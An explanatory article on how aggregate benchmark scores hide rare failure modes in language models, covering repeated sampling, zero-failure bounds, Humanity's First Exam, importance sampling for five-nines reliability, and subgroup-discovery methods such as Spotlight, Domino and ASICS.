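# Detecting rare failure modes in language model outputs that average scores hide

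## How an average score hides a small group of bad outputs

Developers and researchers mostly evaluate large language models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. They usually report the result as one aggregate score, such as 99% correct or 0.6% unsafe responses. This score is useful for comparing models and tracking progress, but it is a poor guide to what happens in a small share of the outputs. When millions of people use a model, that small share can account for most of the harm.

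### From a prompt to a score

A benchmark score starts with a set of prompts, each of which the model answers once or several times. Each sampled answer is called a rollout, and two rollouts of the same prompt can differ because a model normally picks its words partly at random. A judge then labels every output. For a sum with a known answer, the judge can be simple code that compares two strings. To decide whether a reply would help a criminal, the judge is usually another language model or a trained classifier, and a person has to choose the score at which an output counts as a failure. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used a judge with five possible values between 0 and 1 and counted a reply as harmful from 0.75 upwards. A cut-off of 0.5 would have given rates at least as high. As Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI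 Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a failure rate therefore depends on the model, the prompts, the sampling settings and the judge.

A benchmark score is the mean of a model's scores on individual questions. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats those questions as a random draw from a much larger population and writes the score on question i as s_i = x_i + ε_i, where x_i is the model's average score on that question over infinitely many rollouts and ε_i is the random deviation of a single rollout from that average. Two models can have the same benchmark score while their x_i differ widely from question to question.

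Now sort the prompts into groups. A small group whose members have something in common, for instance questions about drug doses written in Welsh, is a subpopulation. If group g makes up a share w_g of the prompts and the model fails on a fraction f_g of its rollouts there, the overall failure rate is the weighted mean

F = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + … + w_k f_k.

A group with a weight of 1% can lower the average score by at most one percentage point, even if the model fails on every prompt in it. The weights also depend on which prompts the benchmark's creators chose, so questions in Welsh about drug doses may be far more common in actual use than in the benchmark.

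### Two models with the same score

Suppose Model A fails on 1% of rollouts for every prompt. Model B fails on 60% of rollouts for a small group that makes up 1% of prompts, and on about 0.404% of rollouts for the rest. Its overall failure rate is 0.01 × 0.60 + 0.99 × 0.00404 ≈ 0.01, so both models score 99%, even though Model B fails 60 times as often as Model A on the small group and less than half as often on all other prompts.

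A random test of 200 prompts will contain two prompts from the group on average, but there is about a 13% chance (0.99^200) that it will contain none. If it contains none, Model B will look like a model that scores 99.6%.

A larger test gives a more precise average score, but that score still doesn't distinguish the two models. If a tester draws prompts at random and takes one rollout of each, every rollout has a 1% chance of failing under either model, so the number of failures follows the same distribution for both. Going from 200 prompts to 200,000 only reduces the standard error on the score from about 0.7 percentage points to about 0.02.

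To tell the models apart, the tester needs either a label for the group or more runs of the prompts that failed. If each failed prompt is run ten more times, about 90% of Model A's will not fail again. Six in ten of Model B's come from the small group, and those keep failing in about six runs out of ten. Miller's decomposition quantifies the difference. The variance of a single answer is 0.0099 for both models. For Model A, all of it comes from random variation between runs of the same prompt, while for Model B a little over a third comes from differences between prompts. Miller recommends repeated answers to reduce the error on the mean, but they also show which prompts lower the mean.

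### Failure cases and failure modes

Repeated runs produce a list of bad outputs, but repairing the model requires knowing what those outputs have in common. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines a failure case as a single test instance on which the model produces an incorrect output, and a failure mode as a recurring pattern of such cases with a common error mechanism or cause. For example, one wrong drug dose is a failure case, while confusing micrograms with milligrams whenever a Welsh prompt abbreviates the unit is a failure mode. Identifying the failure mode lets a tester predict the next error.

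An average pass rate counts failed attempts the same way whether the agent lacked the skill, refused the task or set off the model provider's policy-violation detector. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, describes the institute's tests of agents built on nine models. The agents attempted 71 hacking exercises, producing 6,390 transcripts, which are the full records of their messages, tool calls and tool outputs. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another set off the detector in 30%.

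Thousands of transcripts are too many to sort by hand, so researchers often start from embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, commonly several hundred or more, that represents a text as a point in space. A model computes the numbers so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. "My card was stolen" and "someone took my credit card" are close, for example, although they share few words. The distances depend on which text is embedded. Huang and colleagues note that embedding only the prompt groups failures by topic and lumps different errors together. They therefore have a language model describe each error, and they embed the prompt and description as one text.

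A cluster is a set of points that an algorithm groups together because they lie close to one another. Nobody has to name the groups beforehand, so clustering can reveal a pattern that no one thought to look for. A person or a language model then reads some of the cluster's members and writes a description. For this step, Huang and colleagues supply a few failures from the middle of the cluster and a few from its edge. They pair each edge case with the most similar question that the model answered correctly, so that the description also covers where the failure stops. Even then, a cluster is only a candidate failure mode, because it may mix several errors and some algorithms return groups even when the data contain none.

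### Three ways to be rare

Model B's failures are rare because the kind of input that triggers them is rare. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the term elicitation probability for the chance that one fixed prompt produces a given behaviour when the model is sampled. In Model B's bad group that probability is 0.6, so the failure is easy to see once the test includes such a prompt. A tester can improve the chance of including one by adding more varied prompts, but not by running more rollouts of the prompts already in the test.

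Failures can also be rare on an ordinary prompt found in every test set, because the prompt's elicitation probability is low. A prompt that produces a failure on 1% of rollouts will produce none in five rollouts 95% of the time, and none in 150 rollouts 22% of the time. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, ran 5,694 safety prompts on the model Qwen 2.5 7B, with five rollouts per prompt and with 150. The share of unsafe responses rose only from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe response doubled, from 771 to 1,554. Angell and colleagues ran 10,000 rollouts for each of 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests when it answered once, always choosing the most likely next word, and to 74.0% of them at least once in 10,000 rollouts.

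When the measure is "at least one failure", a single false alarm by the judge is enough to count a prompt as failing. One of the two Broadwaters scored 200 responses by hand and agreed with the automated judge on 80% of them, but found about one in five of the responses it had flagged acceptable. Some of the 1,554 prompts may therefore have been counted as failing by mistake. The new failures were concentrated in certain prompts, though. Among the 4,923 prompts with no failures in five rollouts, 16.0% failed in the deeper run, compared with 40.8% of the tenth that a classifier ranked as riskiest from the prompts' text and embeddings. Ranking prompts by their similarity to prompts that had already failed worked nearly as well. So prompts that fail only occasionally can still form a subpopulation.

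Setting the temperature, the parameter that controls randomness, to zero to remove that randomness can still leave failures. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, found failures in about 5.5% of responses at temperature zero, against 7.6% at temperature 1.0. Those totals don't show how many prompts failed every time, as in Model B, and how many failed occasionally, as in Model A.

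A failure may also be missing from the results because nobody has defined a test for it. A benchmark for leaked passwords will not count deleted databases. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability that the next output will show a failure unlike any seen so far. Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate how likely the next animal is to belong to a new species. The classic method, the Good-Turing estimate of 1953, divides the number of species seen exactly once by the number of animals seen. By the same calculation, 20 kinds of failure seen once each in 200 sessions would suggest a 10% chance that the next session shows a new kind.

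Li and colleagues replaced this with an upper limit on the chance of a new kind of failure, which stays valid however often a developer checks it. They tested it on 5,001 real sessions with coding agents. A language model described the failures, and clustering the embedded descriptions gave 538 categories. When sessions were drawn at random from this pool, the method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to certify that the chance of a new kind of failure had fallen below 10%. The result depends on how narrow the categories are, because narrower categories make more failures count as new. They also assumed that every session an earlier judge had rated 70 or higher had no failures.

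### What zero failures show

Often a test finds nothing. If the true failure rate, also called the base rate, is p, then n independent rollouts all come out clean with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that a clean test leaves plausible, set this probability to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so the limit is about 3/n. Zero failures in 200 rollouts give an upper limit of 1.5%. Kaur works out 0.57% for zero in 520, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. The 95% attached to this limit describes the procedure: if the true rate were above the limit, fewer than one test in twenty would come out clean. To bring the limit down to 1% takes 299 clean prompts, and for 0.1% about 3,000. Kaur also tabulates how often a model with a given failure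 rate passes without a single failure:

| True failure rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Medicine has used the 3/n rule for decades. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises that zero detected events do not show a treatment to be harmless, and that readers should ask how thoroughly events were detected, how many patients the trial followed, and for how long. In a language model test, the thoroughness of detection depends largely on the judge. The number of trials matters just as much, and published results sometimes omit it. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive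 Adversaries* (2026) audits developers' published results and notes that a reported 0% without a denominator or a rounding rule does not establish a count of zero. For example, two failures in 520 trials round to 0%.

The formula also assumes independent trials. Forty prompts with five rollouts each are not 200 independent prompts, and neither are 200 paraphrases of a few templates. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of related prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between their results. With families of ten and a correlation of only 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones. Kaur treats this as a first approximation, but related prompts certainly make a clean result easier to get.

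Even with independent trials, an upper limit on the failure rate applies only to the average over the tested mixture of prompts. A limit of 1.5% is compatible with a model that fails every time on a group making up 1.4% of the prompts. If users send a different mixture, the limit does not apply to them without a further assumption about how the two mixtures relate.

### One in a million

According to Jones and colleagues, evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. If a model has a failure rate of one in a million and handles a million queries a day, the expected number of failures is one a day. The chance of at least one failure on a given day is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. In a footnote, Angell and colleagues equate the expected number of failures with the chance of at least one, but this approximation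 holds only when the expected number is far below one. Over a week, the model will produce seven failures on average, and the chance of having none is about one in a thousand. At a billion queries a day, the same rate means a thousand failures a day on average. To rule out a rate above one in a million based only on a test that finds no failures, a tester would need about three million independent rollouts.

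## Near-perfect scores on easy questions: Humanity's First Exam and the five-nines study

When the best models score close to 100% on a benchmark, developers usually move on to a harder one. Two research groups instead studied the errors that remain on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on simple questions, asking them several times and in several versions. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on about 100,000 versions of each of nine school arithmetic problems to see which versions caused the errors.

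### How Google chose the questions

Google DeepMind and other parts of Google released Humanity's First Exam on 24 November 2026. It has 544 prompts, some with images, in 20 subcategories such as counting objects, basic arithmetic and following formatting instructions. One prompt shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The prompts form 136 families of four, each with one seed question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

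The researchers started with social-media posts showing silly mistakes by newly released models, then added public lists of failures and elementary reasoning exams to build a pilot set of 500 prompts. They annotated these prompts and clustered them into 23 narrow skills, then wrote new seed questions that each tested a single skill. A seed had to be easy to explain, solvable without expertise, and absurd for a leading model to get wrong. It also had to produce at least one error in four rollouts on at least one of five models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6). In May and June 2026, 321 seeds met these conditions.

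### Passing once and passing every time

The exam's scores differ in how they combine repeated answers. Pass@1 is accuracy when the model answers once. Pass@k counts a task as solved if the model gets it right at least once in k attempts, and pass^k only if it gets it right in all k. For one prompt that a model answers correctly with probability p, and with independent rollouts,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

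At p = 0.9 and k = 4, pass@4 is 99.99% and pass^4 is 65.6%.

Kelly and colleagues extend both measures to families of closely related prompts. Family pass^4 requires the model to succeed consistently across repeated rollouts and across the prompts in a family. Family pass@4 measures what the model can do when it has several tries. They call family pass@4 minus family pass^4 the Family Reliability Gap.

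The top five models scored 96% to 98% on pass@1 and 100% on family pass@4. Their family pass^4 averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between family pass@4 and family pass^4 ran from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Faisal identifies the best model as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and writes that even the best model fails nearly 8% of the time. This overstates its failure rate, because nearly 8% is the share of families in which it got at least one answer wrong. Judged by pass@1, 2% to 4% of its answers were wrong.

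### Are the errors scattered or concentrated?

If a model answers 97% of prompts correctly and its errors fall at random, it will get four answers in a row right about 88.5% of the time (0.97^4). The measured average of 85.8% is close to that, which seems to suggest that no group of questions is especially error-prone.

But family pass^4 must depend on more than four answers. If each of four answers is wrong 4% of the time, at most 16% of families can contain a wrong answer. A model with 96% accuracy would therefore score at least 84% on a four-answer measure (82% if its accuracy was rounded up from 95.5%), yet one of the top five scored 80.5%. Four rollouts of each of the four prompts make 16 answers, which fits both the description of the measure and the reported scores. If errors were independent, a model with 97% accuracy would get all 16 answers right for about 61% of families (0.97^16),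 compared with 52% at 96% accuracy and 72% at 98%. All five models scored higher than independent errors would predict.

At the other extreme, a model could fail every time on 3% of the families and never on the rest. Its family pass^4 and family pass@4 would then both be 97%, but the top models scored 100% on family pass@4. The actual results are between these extremes. A model with 97% accuracy and 85.8% on family pass^4 makes all its errors in about 14% of the families, or 19 of the 136, and gets roughly one answer in five wrong there. Scattered errors would have affected about 52 families. The errors are therefore concentrated, but in families that the models usually get right.

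The Family Reliability Gap measures inconsistency, so it can mislead a tester who is looking for errors concentrated in a few families. Of two models with 97% accuracy, the one with scattered errors has a gap of about 39 points, while the one that always fails on the same few families has no gap. A tester has to read the gap together with pass@1. With only 136 families, the standard error on a score of 85.8% is about three points, so small differences between neighbouring models mean little.

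Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of the wrong answers were on visual perception prompts. The significance of that figure depends on how many of the prompts were visual. If half were, the error rate on visual prompts would be 2.7 times the rate on the others, but if 73% were, the two rates would be equal. The effect of reasoning is better evidence that visual errors differ in kind from the others. Letting a model write out more intermediate steps before answering helped far less on visual prompts than on text and symbolic ones. A model that has miscounted the mugs in the picture will not necessarily correct the count by reasoning for longer.

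### Questions chosen because a model failed them

The seed filter gave each question 20 chances to cause an error, four on each of five models. A question that every model gets wrong 10% of the time would have an 88% chance of passing the filter. That chance falls to 18% at an error rate of 1%, and to 2% at 0.1%. The exam therefore contains far more troublesome questions than a random sample of easy ones would, and 85.8% is weak evidence of how reliably a model answers everyday questions. On a random sample, scores would almost certainly be higher, and errors would probably be more concentrated, because most of the questions would cause none.

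Software engineers have long known this trade-off. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, separates testing to discover faults from testing to assess reliability. Tests that represent the intended use may reveal fewer unknown faults, but they give stronger evidence of how the system will perform for its users. Humanity's First Exam is closer to a test for discovering faults, since it can show that a fault exists and whether a new model still has it.

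The filter also affects comparisons between models. The errors of the five models on the panel helped determine which questions were chosen, and some of those errors may be peculiar to these models. GPT-6.2 Astra was not on the panel, so it does not have this disadvantage. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the exam over six months, and some of that progress may come from this difference. Google is also running a public competition until 15 December to collect new questions that today's models get wrong. If these enter the exam, scores will be comparable only between models that answer the same version.

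### One bad multiplication

Four prompts per family are too few to show exactly what triggers an error. Kim and colleagues could find out because they generated questions from templates. They took word problems from GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school maths questions, and turned the names and numbers into parameters. In one template, a farmer has a field of 10 to 50 hectares (or square yards), with 2 to 61 fruits on each hectare (or square yard), and harvests every few months. The question is how many fruits he can harvest in a year. A formula gives the correct answer, so the study doesn't need a language model to judge the responses.

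The study tested three small models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b at its low reasoning setting and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Each model answered each question K times, and its most common answer counted as its response. A model failed a question if that answer was wrong or there was a tie, so one wrong answer among the K was not enough to count as a failure.

The failures clustered around particular numbers. In the juggling template, 82% of gpt-oss's failures came from questions with the fraction 2/7, one of 31 fractions used. When asked for two-sevenths of 84 balls, the model answered 12 instead of 24. In a template about sweetened drinks, 86% of Qwen's failures came from recipes with one part water. Qwen converted the cup of water into 16 teaspoons, although the problem needed no conversion. The question does add teaspoons of sugar to cups of water, which may have led to the mistake.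 In the harvest template, 81% of Gemini's failures came from questions with a field size of 35, where Gemini multiplied 35 × 43 incorrectly.

Majority voting strengthens this pattern because it removes errors that occur in only a few of the K answers. Gemini's failure rate on the harvest template fell from 0.870% with four answers per vote to 0.095% with sixteen, and almost all the remaining failures involved 35 × 43. A user who asks only once is exposed to both occasional and systematic errors. The finding that failures are systematic is well supported for majority answers, but much less so for single answers.

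### Sampling where the failures are

Kim and colleagues wanted to measure failure rates near one in 100,000, which corresponds to 99.999% accuracy, or "five nines". With random sampling, a standard error of one in a million at that rate requires

n ≈ p/ε² = 10⁻⁵/(10⁻⁶)² = 10⁷ runs.

Their method draws more questions from the regions where the model fails and then corrects the result for having done so. This correction is known as importance sampling, and testers can also apply it to a model's outputs instead of its inputs. Write P(Z) for the probability of drawing question Z when all questions are equally likely, and Q(Z) for its probability under the skewed sampling. The procedure, which finds Q by the cross-entropy method, runs as follows:

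1. Start with Q equal to P, so that every value of every parameter is equally likely.
2. Draw N questions from Q, run the model, and keep the questions it failed.
3. Give each failed question a weight of P(Z)/Q(Z). For each parameter separately, work out what share of the total weight falls on each value.
4. Form the new Q from 10% of these shares and 90% of the old Q. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for ten rounds in all, leaving Q unchanged after any round without failures.
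5. Mix in a fraction λ of the original P, so that every question keeps some chance of being drawn. The study tried values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5.
6. Draw M questions from this final mixture, written Q̃, and estimate the failure rate as μ̂ = (1/M) Σ f(Z_i) P(Z_i)/Q̃(Z_i), where f is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.
7. Calculate the standard deviation σ̂ of the weighted results. The 99% confidence interval is μ̂ ± 2.58 σ̂/√M.

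A simplified version of the harvest template shows why this works. There are 9 × 60 = 540 combinations of field size and fruits per unit. If the model fails on half of the questions with 35 × 43 and on no others, its true failure rate is 1 in 1,080, or 0.0926%. In 10,000 evenly drawn questions, a tester will see about nine failures, and the estimate will have a relative standard error of about 33%. If skewed sampling instead draws 35 × 43 half the time, the tester will see about 2,500 failures, each with a weight of (1/540)/(1/2) = 1/270. The estimate is still 2,500/270/10,000 = 0.0926%, but its relative standard error falls to 1.7%. Sampling evenly would take about 3.6 million questions to reach the same precision.

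Searching for the bad region also takes runs, and Kim and colleagues count them. For four of their cases, the table gives the majority-vote failure rate, followed by the number of runs that even sampling needs for each run of their method, at λ = 0.1.

| Model and template | 4 answers per vote | 8 answers per vote | 16 answers per vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, harvest | 0.870%, 1.06 | 0.127%, 2.75 | 0.095%, 156.22 |
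| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, fish length | 0.150%, 3.68 | 0.090%, 6.50 | 0.061%, 16.41 |
| gpt-oss-20b, juggling | not reported | 0.142%, 2.89 | 0.052%, 2.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, popcorn | 5.54%, 1.12 | 3.37%, 0.99 | 2.59%, 1.00 |

The saving of 156 times is an outlier. The next largest saving for any model and template is about 17 times, and the method saves nothing on the popcorn template, where Gemini's failures are common and spread out. Even the smaller savings make useful comparisons practical. On the fish-length template with 16 answers per vote, gpt-oss failed on 0.025% of questions, Gemini on 0.033% and Qwen on 0.061%. All three exceed 99.9% accuracy, and their confidence intervals do not overlap.

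### What the estimate assumes

The estimate is correct on average because step 5 ensures that Q̃ gives every question that can fail some chance of being drawn. A single run can still miss a second group of failures. With λ = 0.1, only about 1,000 of 10,000 draws come from the even distribution. If the search has overlooked a group that makes up one question in 10,000, those draws will include a member of it in only about 10% of runs. In the other 90%, the estimate will be too low, and the confidence interval won't show it because it is calculated from the failures that turned up.

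Kim and colleagues checked for this by repeating each estimate on 100 separate samples. They reported savings only for settings where at least 98 of the 100 intervals contained the true rate. They knew that rate from a billion draws on a stored pool of 16 to 40 answers per question. They also chose the best combinations of search size and final sample size after seeing the results. A tester with a new model has no known true rate to check against and must choose the settings in advance, so the published savings are closer to a best case.

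Because step 3 treats each parameter separately, the method works best when a few values cause most of the failures. If a model failed on 35 × 43 and on 20 × 17, the sampling would also favour 35 × 17 and 20 × 43 and waste runs on them. Nine of the 27 pairs of model and template had too few failures to study. For a case with no failures, the study can give only an upper limit on the failure rate, here 0.00053%.

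The tester chooses both P and the parameters. As with any benchmark, the measured rate holds only for the chosen mix of questions, which here makes every field size equally likely. The search can only find patterns in parameters that someone has written down, such as a field size or a fraction, and ordinary prompts don't come with a list of these.

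## Finding the inputs on which a model fails: Spotlight, Domino and sparse autoencoders

The first methods for finding weak groups without a list of parameters were developed for image classifiers, which sort pictures into classes such as "fracture" and "no fracture". Nobody labels an X-ray with everything that might confuse a classifier, so researchers looked for groups in the numbers that a network computes from each picture. Others later adapted the idea to language model prompts.

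### Collapsed lungs with and without a drain

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term hidden stratification for unrecognised subsets within a class that can affect a model's performance. For instance, the label "lung cancer" covers both solid and subsolid tumours, and a model may perform much better on one than the other. In one experiment, a radiologist sorted 643 hip fractures into subtypes. The model detected 98.1% of all the fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. It missed about 12 fractures in total, including about four of the 38 subtle ones.

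Sorting by hand only reveals subtypes that someone thought to label. A radiologist therefore also looked through the mistakes of a model for detecting pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube commonly used to treat it. The model's AUC, the chance that it gives a random case with the condition a higher score than a random case without it, was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Since 80% of the cases had a drain, the overall figure mostly reflected patients who were already being treated, even though the untreated patients were the ones in danger.

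The researchers then tried to find such groups automatically with k-means, which divides points into k clusters around k centres. They applied it to the features from the model's last layer and compared clusters with high and low error rates, ignoring any cluster of 100 images or fewer. Drains appeared in 84% of the images in the low-error cluster and 17% of those in the high-error cluster. On bone X-rays the clusters barely differed, with metal hardware appearing in 26% of one and 29% of the other. K-means ignores errors when it forms clusters, so it can separate the cases the model gets right from those it gets wrong only if the features already do.

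*Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically relevant failure modes do not always correspond to the patient data that developers have, so hospital records are not enough to find them either.

### Spotlight: searching for a region of high loss

d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2022), in *The Spotlight*, searched for the errors directly. Their method uses the final hidden layer of a network, which holds the numbers computed just before the answer. Each test input i has a position x_i in that layer and a loss ℓ_i, which is large when the model is confident and wrong. A spotlight is a ball with centre μ, and it gives each input a weight between 0 and 1 that falls with distance from the centre:

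k_i = max(1 − τ‖x_i − μ‖², 0)

A larger τ makes the ball smaller. The method looks for the μ and τ that maximise the weighted average loss,

Σ k_i ℓ_i / Σ k_i, subject to Σ k_i ≥ S.

Without the condition on S, the best spotlight would contain only the input with the highest loss. Because no weight exceeds 1, the condition forces the ball to cover at least S inputs. The ball must also be one connected region, so it can't just collect the worst errors from across the dataset. In a test on Amazon reviews, the worst errors were almost all mislabelled reviews, such as one that complained that one star was too high but was labelled as four or five stars.

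S limits how rare a group the method can isolate. Spotlights covering 0.1% of the data were too small to show what their inputs had in common, and those covering 10% included too many inputs with low losses. d'Eon and colleagues chose 2% for images and 5% for other data. In a sample of 20,000 reviews, a 5% spotlight has a total weight of at least 1,000, so a failure that affects 20 reviews can account for at most 2% of that weight. To find more groups, the method reduces the losses of inputs it has already covered and searches again.

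On the Amazon reviews, the first spotlight picked out reviews in Spanish, which the model consistently classified as negative because it was trained only on English. The second picked out long-winded reviews of novels. The results for chest X-rays were less clear. The researchers found images with a letter "R" at the side and images with very high contrast, but both groups were easy to spot without Spotlight by looking at the images with the highest losses. The researchers did not know enough radiology to judge the other groups.

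They also ran a test in which the failing group was known in advance. They took 3,000 images in ten broad classes, each with six subclasses, and randomised the labels of one subclass of 50 images so that the model's answers there would mostly count as wrong. Over 600 runs, Spotlight usually had an F1 score of around 0.7. F1 combines the share of the reported group that belongs to the true group with the share of the true group that the method found. Ordinary clustering sometimes did as well but often did much worse. The group was fairly easy to find, though, because with ten classes to draw from, about nine in ten of the random labels would be wrong, and few real groups have an error rate of 90%.

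### Domino: grouping by content and error together

*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training pushes deep networks to ignore differences that are irrelevant to the label. If such a difference, for example in scanner settings, still causes errors, the affected images may not lie close together in the embeddings from the model's final hidden layer.

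Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, took their embeddings from separate models trained on matched images and texts, such as CLIP. They then fitted a mixture model, which assumes that each input belongs to one of a fixed number of groups. Every group has its own bell-shaped distribution of embeddings, its own mix of true labels and its own mix of predictions. Fitting the model means maximising

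Σ_i log Σ_j P(S_j) · P(z_i | S_j) · P(y_i | S_j)^γ · P(ŷ_i | S_j)^γ,

where S_j stands for membership of group j, z_i is the embedding of input i, y_i its true label and ŷ_i the model's prediction. At γ = 0, labels and predictions have no influence, and the method is ordinary clustering by content. At a very high γ, the groups become the cells of a table of true labels against predictions, for example "all cars that the model missed", whatever the pictures show. A value in between favours groups that share both a subject and a type of error.

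The formula has no counterpart to Spotlight's S. The fixed number of groups discourages tiny ones somewhat, because using one group for a handful of images leaves fewer groups to fit the rest. Tiny groups can still form, however, because a bell curve can shrink onto a single image and raise the likelihood without limit. Software for fitting such mixtures therefore usually sets a minimum width for each curve.

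Domino also describes each group in words. It takes the group's average embedding, subtracts the average embedding of the group's most common class, and picks the closest match from a list of thousands of phrases. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* shows two groups that Domino found for a widely used classifier's "car" class, photographs taken from inside cars and photographs of racing cars.

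To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 settings, each with a model and at least one known group on which the model did badly. In some settings the group was rare, at 1% to 10% of its class. In others the model had learned a misleading correlation, or many of the group's labels were wrong. Domino identified 36% of the groups, while no earlier method identified more than 23%. On natural images, it ranked the group's exact name or a synonym first for 35% of the rare groups and among the top ten for 57%.

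The comparison between methods used precision-at-10, the share of the ten highest-ranked images in a reported group that belong to the true group. A method can get a perfect score by finding only ten images out of hundreds. Still, the results support the objection to using a model's own embeddings. With trained models and natural images, replacing CLIP's embeddings with the classifier's own lowered precision by nearly 15 percentage points. The gap was much smaller where the model relied on a misleading cue, because a cue that the model uses shows up in its final layer.

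Domino's advantage over Spotlight is less certain. d'Eon and colleagues write that the results reported for Spotlight do not match their own experience, and they suspect that low learning rates hurt its performance. On natural images with misleading correlations, simply sorting images by true label and prediction worked better than Domino. Stanford AI Lab acknowledges that Domino misses more than 60% of the groups even in its own developers' tests.

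### What people make of the groups

These tests score a method against a known group. In practice, a person has to look at the images and work out what they have in common. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) evaluated this step with people and found that a description can fit most images in a group even though the model does not underperform on all images of that kind. For example, most missed cars in a group may be red while the model still recognises nearly all red cars. Different people also gave different explanations for the same group.

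A tester who has a description should therefore collect other inputs that fit it and measure the failure rate on those. Counting how many images in the original group match the description is not enough, and the study warns researchers against judging their algorithms by that count.

### ASICS: writing the description first

With language models, the description can come before the group. Sobhani, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can Categorize System Inputs for Performance Analysis*, introduced a method called ASICS, which works in three stages:

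1. A language model reads batches of prompts and proposes categories, each with a title and a description.
2. A second step removes vague categories. A language model checks 20 prompts against each description, and the category goes if the model cannot decide on two or more of them.
3. A language model decides which of all the prompts belong to each remaining category, and the method calculates the average score there.

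In one experiment, people chose between answers from Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Opus to the same prompts, and preferred Llama's 52% of the time. The researchers used 30% of the data to find categories of prompts and the other 70% to test them. A category had to contain more than 16 prompts, and the rate at which people preferred Llama in it had to differ from the overall rate by more than 10 percentage points.

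The minimum size excludes the smallest groups but gives little protection against chance. If Llama's true rate in a category of 17 prompts is the same as its overall rate, the observed rate will still differ by more than 10 points about 47% of the time. The held-out 70% therefore matters far more than the thresholds. Sobhani and colleagues tested five categories on it with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 0.05 significance threshold by the number of tests. Only one result was significant: people preferred Llama for just 35% of requests to make a text more professional or clearer. Its apparent strength in psychological insight, at 60%, was not significant.

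The method also depends on the language model that assigns prompts to categories. When human annotators saw one prompt from inside a category and one from outside, their majority choice agreed with Claude 3 Opus on 92% of 321 pairs. When they judged whether a single prompt belonged to a category, agreement was 83%.

ASICS found larger differences on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

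| Category | GPT-4o | CodeLlama-70B | DeepSeek-Coder-33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 60.5% | 49.1% | 50.6% |
| Network operations | 37.3% | 39.0% | 27.1% |
| Web scraping and APIs | 39.6% | 41.7% | 33.3% |

GPT-4o's drop of more than 20 points in both categories was statistically significant. Sobhani and colleagues also highlight that CodeLlama overtakes GPT-4o in both, but the evidence for this is much weaker. CodeLlama probably solved only one more task than GPT-4o in each category, since the percentages fit 23 and 22 solved tasks out of 59 for network operations, and 20 and 19 out of 48 for web scraping.

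In a further experiment on school maths questions, four older Claude models scored 10 to 38 points lower in the categories that ASICS found than on the whole benchmark. However, the category scores came from 370 new questions that Claude 3 Opus wrote, while the overall scores came from the original questions. Some of the drop may therefore be due to the new questions being harder or having wrong answer keys.

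### Scoring a model by concept

ASICS can only find categories that a language model proposes. In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues instead started from a fixed list of concepts inside the model. They obtained these concepts from a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that learns to rewrite a model's internal activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and to rebuild the activations from those numbers. Because so few entries are nonzero at once, many come to correspond to a recognisable concept. Software then writes a label for each entry, such as "Cooking time durations in recipe instructions".

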